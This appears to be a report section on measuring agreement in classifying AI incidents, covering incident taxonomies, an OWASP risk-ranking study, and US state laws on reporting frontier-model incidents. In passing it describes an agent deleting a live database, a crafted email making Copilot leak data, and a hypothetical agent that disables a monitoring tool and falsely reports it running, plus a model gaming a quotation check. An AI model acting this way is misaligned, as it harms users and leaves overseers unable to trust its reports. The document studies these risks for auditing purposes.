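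Finally, the reference judges are also language models, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics on questions that the available evidence could not answer, and counted a failure when a dishonest answer scored at least as well as an honest one. For 45 deliberately difficult questions, they kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest. The failure rate was 33 percent with Claude Opus 5, 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

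Medicare's auditors can sometimes settle such disagreements with outside evidence, such as a transfusion or a hospital stay. Someone auditing a chatbot's advice about a feverish baby usually has no such evidence, unless someone finds out what the parents did and how the baby fared.

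## How consistently AI incidents and failures can be classified

When no outside evidence can settle what an AI system did, an auditor depends on different readers putting the same event in the same category, but honest readers often disagree. This makes gaming hard to detect, because a developer can pick the most convenient of several defensible categories, and an auditor who objects can only offer another opinion.

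### When 90 percent agreement is poor

Suppose two readers each go through 100 incident reports and mark the ones in which an AI system deceived someone. Both mark the same 4 reports and leave the same 86 unmarked. They split on the other 10, each marking 5 that the other did not. They agree on 90 percent of the reports, but each marked only 9 in all, and two people who marked 9 percent at random would agree about 84 percent of the time (0.09² + 0.91² = 0.836). Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, is therefore low:

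κ = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39

At least one reader saw deception in 14 reports, but both saw it in only 4. Each reader would report 9 cases, so the totals would not show this disagreement.

Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If both readers had marked the same 45 reports, left another 45 unmarked and disagreed on the other 10, they would still agree on 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80. Comparing kappas from collections with different mixes of incidents is therefore risky.

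Krippendorff's alpha is a close relative that works with any number of readers and with missing labels:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the first example, it also comes to 0.39.

A classifier can also have a high kappa and still confuse similar categories. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had a language model sort 20 security controls, such as monitoring rules, by function. Its kappa with a human expert was 0.85. But when given eight pairs of nearly identically worded descriptions of controls with different functions, the model told only three pairs apart. Rewording a description without changing its meaning changed the label about one time in five. The sample was small, but it suggests that errors are concentrated at the boundaries between categories, where a developer would also have the most room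 to argue.

### The lists in use for AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, hosts several taxonomies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has its own reporting framework.

| Scheme | Main question | How it sorts incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, from a Georgetown University research center | What harm occurred? | Tangible or intangible, actual or possible, then by type, such as injury or financial loss |
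| GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures) | Why did the system fail? | The system's goal, its technology and the technical cause, with each label "known" or "potential" |
| MIT causal taxonomy | How did the risk arise? | By who or what caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it arose |
| MIT domain taxonomy | What kind of risk was it? | Seven domains with 24 subdomains |
| OECD framework | What should a report contain? | 29 criteria, including the type of harm, who was affected and the cause |

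In their July 2026 review, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues see little harm in having several taxonomies, because they help answer different questions and a database can use more than one. But nobody has applied any of them to the whole AI Incident Database, so counts of incidents by category cover only part of it.

The review found a more serious disagreement over what counts as an incident. The OECD's definition and the European Union's AI Act require actual harm. The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses, and AIAAIC, another public collection, accepts events that could have caused harm.

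Requiring actual harm can greatly change how many incidents a database counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 public records about AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. In one record, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed. Someone suffered a real consequence in 184 of the records, so a database that required actual harm would exclude the other 303.

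The 38 percent share of records with real harm depends on which kinds of records were collected, so it doesn't measure how dangerous agents are. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations made up 285 of the records but accounted for only 5 of the 184 harms. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if agents caused just as much damage.

The people who maintain incident databases also have to decide what counts as one incident. Kumar and colleagues count a whole attack campaign as one record, however many victims it had. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs in many places is one incident or hundreds.

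### Three models vote on 6,639 incidents

The largest of these studies used language models as the readers. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead the OWASP project, compared the experts' ranking with reported incidents.

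Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories. Most of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and 342 came from AIAAIC. Lambros and Wilson measured each category's precision, the share of its incidents that a human reviewer agreed belonged there. Precision ranged from 93 percent for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, to 13 percent for attacks on vector stores, the databases that some applications use to look up text.

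Many of the disagreements came from overlapping categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, a weaponized use of AI and possibly an attack through video, and the list has a separate category for each. Attackers also often expose a system's hidden instructions in order to write a better prompt injection, so one attack can fit both categories.

Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts for these errors. The core of such a correction is

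true incidents ≈ labeled incidents × precision / recall

where recall is the share of true cases that the models found. Suppose the models put 100 incidents in a category with a precision of 13 percent and find half of the true cases. The corrected count is 100 × 0.13 / 0.5, or 26. If the true precision were 8 or 20 percent, the count would be 16 or 40, so a small uncertainty about precision becomes a large one about the total. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model that carries this uncertainty through to the ranking. For most categories, the plausible ranks spanned ten or more of the 20 positions.

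The correction is only as reliable as the error rates it uses. Nobody checked precision on the AIAAIC incidents, so the model uses an assumed average of about 50 percent. For 16 of the 20 categories, it also uses an assumed average recall of about 1 percent on those incidents. With those two averages, the formula would give an estimate of 500 incidents for every ten labeled. Lambros and Wilson also write that low precision calls for a large upward correction, but the correction should be downward unless recall is also low.

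The answer key also has problems. One reviewer labeled 1,200 incidents without seeing the models' votes, then saw the votes and made a final decision. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75 percent of the time, but the final label differed on only 553 incidents, or 46 percent. If both figures cover the full 1,200, the reviewer switched to the models' answer in at least about 350 cases. The reviewer may have noticed things they had missed after seeing the votes, or may have deferred to the models. A second, independent reviewer could have helped show which happened, and Lambros and Wilson call the lack of one their central limitation.

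The study is also unclear about incidents that fit no category. Lambros and Wilson report that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents out of scope. Elsewhere they say that the classifier behind their ranking never labeled an incident out of scope, although about 38 percent of the answer key was. If the second account is right, the raw counts include many incidents that should not be in any category.

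The study's headline kappa of 0.20 measures agreement between the experts' ranking of risks and the ranking from the corrected counts, not agreement between people classifying incidents. Its 90 percent interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57. Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, but they came twelfth and second in the incident data.

The classification reproduced only 26 percent of the labels that another OWASP group had separately assigned to 46 incidents involving AI agents. Its order of the categories, however, correlated at 0.92 with the order in the answer key. The correlation can be high despite errors on individual incidents because those errors can partly cancel out in the totals. But the answer key came from the same reviewer's decisions, so the result does not show that a different expert would have produced the same order.

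### Two people code incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or could plausibly have done so. The team recorded the type of harm and the main way the system failed in each incident. Two members independently coded the same random sample of 150 incidents before discussing their answers.

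| What the coders judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Category of harm | Alpha | 0.73 |
| Main way the system failed | Alpha | 0.67 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Kappa | 0.58 |

By Klaus Krippendorff's own convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional. (The 0.73 for harm is not comparable to the 73 percent agreement between teams of diagnosis coders, which made no allowance for chance.)

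The coders used the worst-case flag when they could not confirm from a report whether the harm had fully happened. The flag's low kappa suggests that unrealized harm is hard to judge, even for two people using the same codebook. If so, agreeing to include near misses in the definition would not be enough to make counts of them consistent.

Failures are difficult to code when an incident fits more than one category. A weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues, whose scheme allows only one main failure per incident, coded this as a reliability failure because the detector was wrong. They also note that no person had confirmed the alarm before the police responded, so another coder might reasonably have chosen inadequate oversight.

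The weak agreement on failures affects the study's finer categories more than its main conclusion. Jiao and colleagues found that deployment, governance and misuse accounted for far more incidents than faults in the model itself. The coders had the most trouble separating violations of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Both categories in each pair belong to the same broader group, so confusing them doesn't change the group's total. The count of 779 incidents for organizational and deployment failures is therefore probably more reliable than the count of 398 for norm violations. An auditor could publish the broad categories as findings and use the finer ones to search the records.

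Both coders belonged to the team that ran the study, so outsiders with only the written codebook might agree less.

### Records that fit no category

Kumar and colleagues handled poor fits more openly. They mapped their 487 records to OWASP's separate list of ten risks for AI agents and marked 36 as out of scope instead of leaving them blank or forcing them into the nearest category. Most of the 36 involved physical systems that misperceived their surroundings or planned badly, which the list was not meant to cover. Readers can therefore distinguish records that nobody has classified from those that someone examined but could not place. A rapid increase in out-of-scope records would also suggest that the list needed revision.

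They allowed several categories per record, with an average of about two, and flagged 113 records where it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. They then recalculated the results under different assumptions about these records. Among incidents in which an agent acted, 33 percent involved real harm, but the figure could be anywhere from 27 to 42 percent depending on how the debatable records are classified. Reporting the range lets readers see how much the result depends on judgment.

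The registry has no statistic for agreement between coders. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly do not call this independent coding. They disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for AI agents.

### What developers must report by law

Nobody gains or loses much money from a label in these databases. New state laws attach consequences to some similar categories. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law limits to four kinds:

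- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
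- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

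New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version set much higher thresholds, such as death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The reporting deadline is stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report and must do so whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Enforcement starts in January 2027, and the final amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

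Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. A summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers an incident | Reasonably believes one occurred | Learns of an incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
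| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |

Illinois requires an audit that the other two states do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on compliance with the law's framework requirements, which concern the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find that a developer followed its plan without checking whether the developer had classified a particular event correctly.

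### The incentive to undercode

Medicare usually pays more for a more serious category, but under these laws a more serious category means a report to the government and perhaps an investigation. A developer avoids both if an event falls just below the threshold, so it has a reason to classify events as less serious than they are.

The earlier formula for upcoding also works in this direction. Suppose that reporting an event would cost the developer C in scrutiny, legal fees and lost business. If it stays silent, the state finds out with probability p, and the developer then bears the same cost plus a penalty F. Silence pays on average when

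C > p × (C + F)

If an unreported incident has a 10 percent chance of discovery and the penalty is $1 million, a company saves money on average by staying silent whenever a report would cost more than about $111,000. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much in about two hours.

The conclusion that developers will undercode is inferred from the Medicare record and this arithmetic, not from a documented case. The closest parallel in the Medicare evidence is the concern that hospitals would reclassify returning patients to avoid readmission penalties. Several factors could make undercoding less likely. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which gives developers less reason to avoid reporting. The law also protects employees who disclose certain serious dangers or violations, and members of the public can file reports, so the chance of discovery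 may be well above 10 percent. A company caught hiding an incident could also suffer far more from the publicity than from the penalty.

Of California's four categories, the one for deception leaves the most room for undercoding. The other three require actual harm, and two of those require death or bodily injury, which hospitals and police record independently. A developer could still dispute whether its model caused the harm. The deception category depends almost entirely on judgment. Suppose an AI agent working inside the company switches off a monitoring tool and writes in its summary that the tool was running. The developer could call the false summary a mistake, describe the work as a test, or say that the catastrophic risk did not materially rise. Diagnoses in Medicare's payment formula differ in the same way, with malnutrition depending more on judgment than a heart attack does.

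New York's "reasonably believe" standard makes it harder to delay a report by leaving the investigation unfinished. It doesn't help with the argument about the agent, because New York uses the same definition.

Many harmful events also fall outside the laws' four categories. If an agent deletes a customer's database by mistake, but nobody is hurt, the loss is far below $1 billion and the agent did not deceive its developer, none of the categories applies, and leaving the event unreported is correct coding. The number of critical safety incidents will therefore be a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

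An auditor looking for undercoding would have to examine events that the developer decided not to report. California requires the developer to explain why an incident qualifies, but only for incidents it reports. If developers also logged borderline events and their reasons for rejecting them, an auditor could have independent readers classify a random sample. As in the hospital audits, the direction of the errors would help distinguish honest confusion from deliberate underreporting, because confusion should produce some unnecessary reports as well as some missing ones. However, a developer that fears the penalty might also report too much.

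### Attaching evidence to each category

One way to make such decisions easier to check is to require evidence for each of them. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, proposed a system of this kind in September for checking doctors' bills in Germany. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary software finds the version of the fee catalog that applied on the treatment date. It checks that each code exists, that the doctor did not bill it too often, and that no two codes exclude each other.
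2. A language model reads the doctor's note and decides, for each billed item, whether the note supports it, contradicts it or lacks required information.
3. For "supports" and "contradicts", the model must quote the note. Software searches for the exact words, and if it can't find any of the quotations, it marks the decision as incomplete.
4. Fixed rules combine the results. The system approves a bill only if every item passes, and it abstains if it lacks a rule or a valid judgment, unless something else already requires rejection.

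For example, if a doctor bills for taking blood and the note says no blood was taken, the model should answer "contradicts" and quote that sentence. A human auditor can then check the decision in seconds.

Hölter and colleagues tested four small open models on 36 invented cases. For comparison, each model also decided each case in a single request that included the whole catalog, without having to quote anything. A false acceptance is a bill that the system approved but should not have.

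| Model | Correct with evidence rules | False acceptances | Correct in a single request | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | 28 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| MedGemma, 27B | 22 | 5 | 19 | 14 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 33 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 28 | 1 | 32 | 0 |

Across the four models, the evidence rules reduced false acceptances from 16 to 6, but nearly all of the improvement came from MedGemma. Correct decisions fell from 118 to 111 out of 144, and the quotation rule caused some of this loss. The rule overturned 21 judgments across this system and a second version in which the models were not told what a note must contain. Of those judgments, 19 had been right. In one of the 19, the note recorded that the doctor had not performed an examination. Gemma correctly answered "contradicts" but supplied no quotation, so the system abstained instead of rejecting the bill.

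Telling the models exactly what the note had to contain helped more consistently. The four models together recognized missing information in 44 of 56 judgments with these requirements, and in 29 without them. This suggests that an AI auditor could gain a good deal just by writing down the evidence each category requires.

The test was small, with one run per model. Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases and their answers, and two of the researchers jointly edited them, so nobody measured whether independent experts would agree on the answers.

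The quotation check is also weak, because it confirms only that the quoted words appear in the note, not that they are relevant. Even a single matching letter or digit passes. A model trained against this check could learn to attach any phrase from the note to the answer that earns the most. The system also can't detect a false note, just as an auditor who rereads only the medical record can't.

The design also examines only billed items, so it would miss a service that the doctor left off. But in incident reporting, the worrying cases are the ones a developer leaves out. To adapt the design, a regulator could require developers to justify each decision that an event does *not* qualify by quoting logs that neither their staff nor the AI system could edit. For the agent that switched off its monitoring, the developer would have to quote a log entry that supports calling the event a test. If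 it found none, the event would stay on the list as unresolved.
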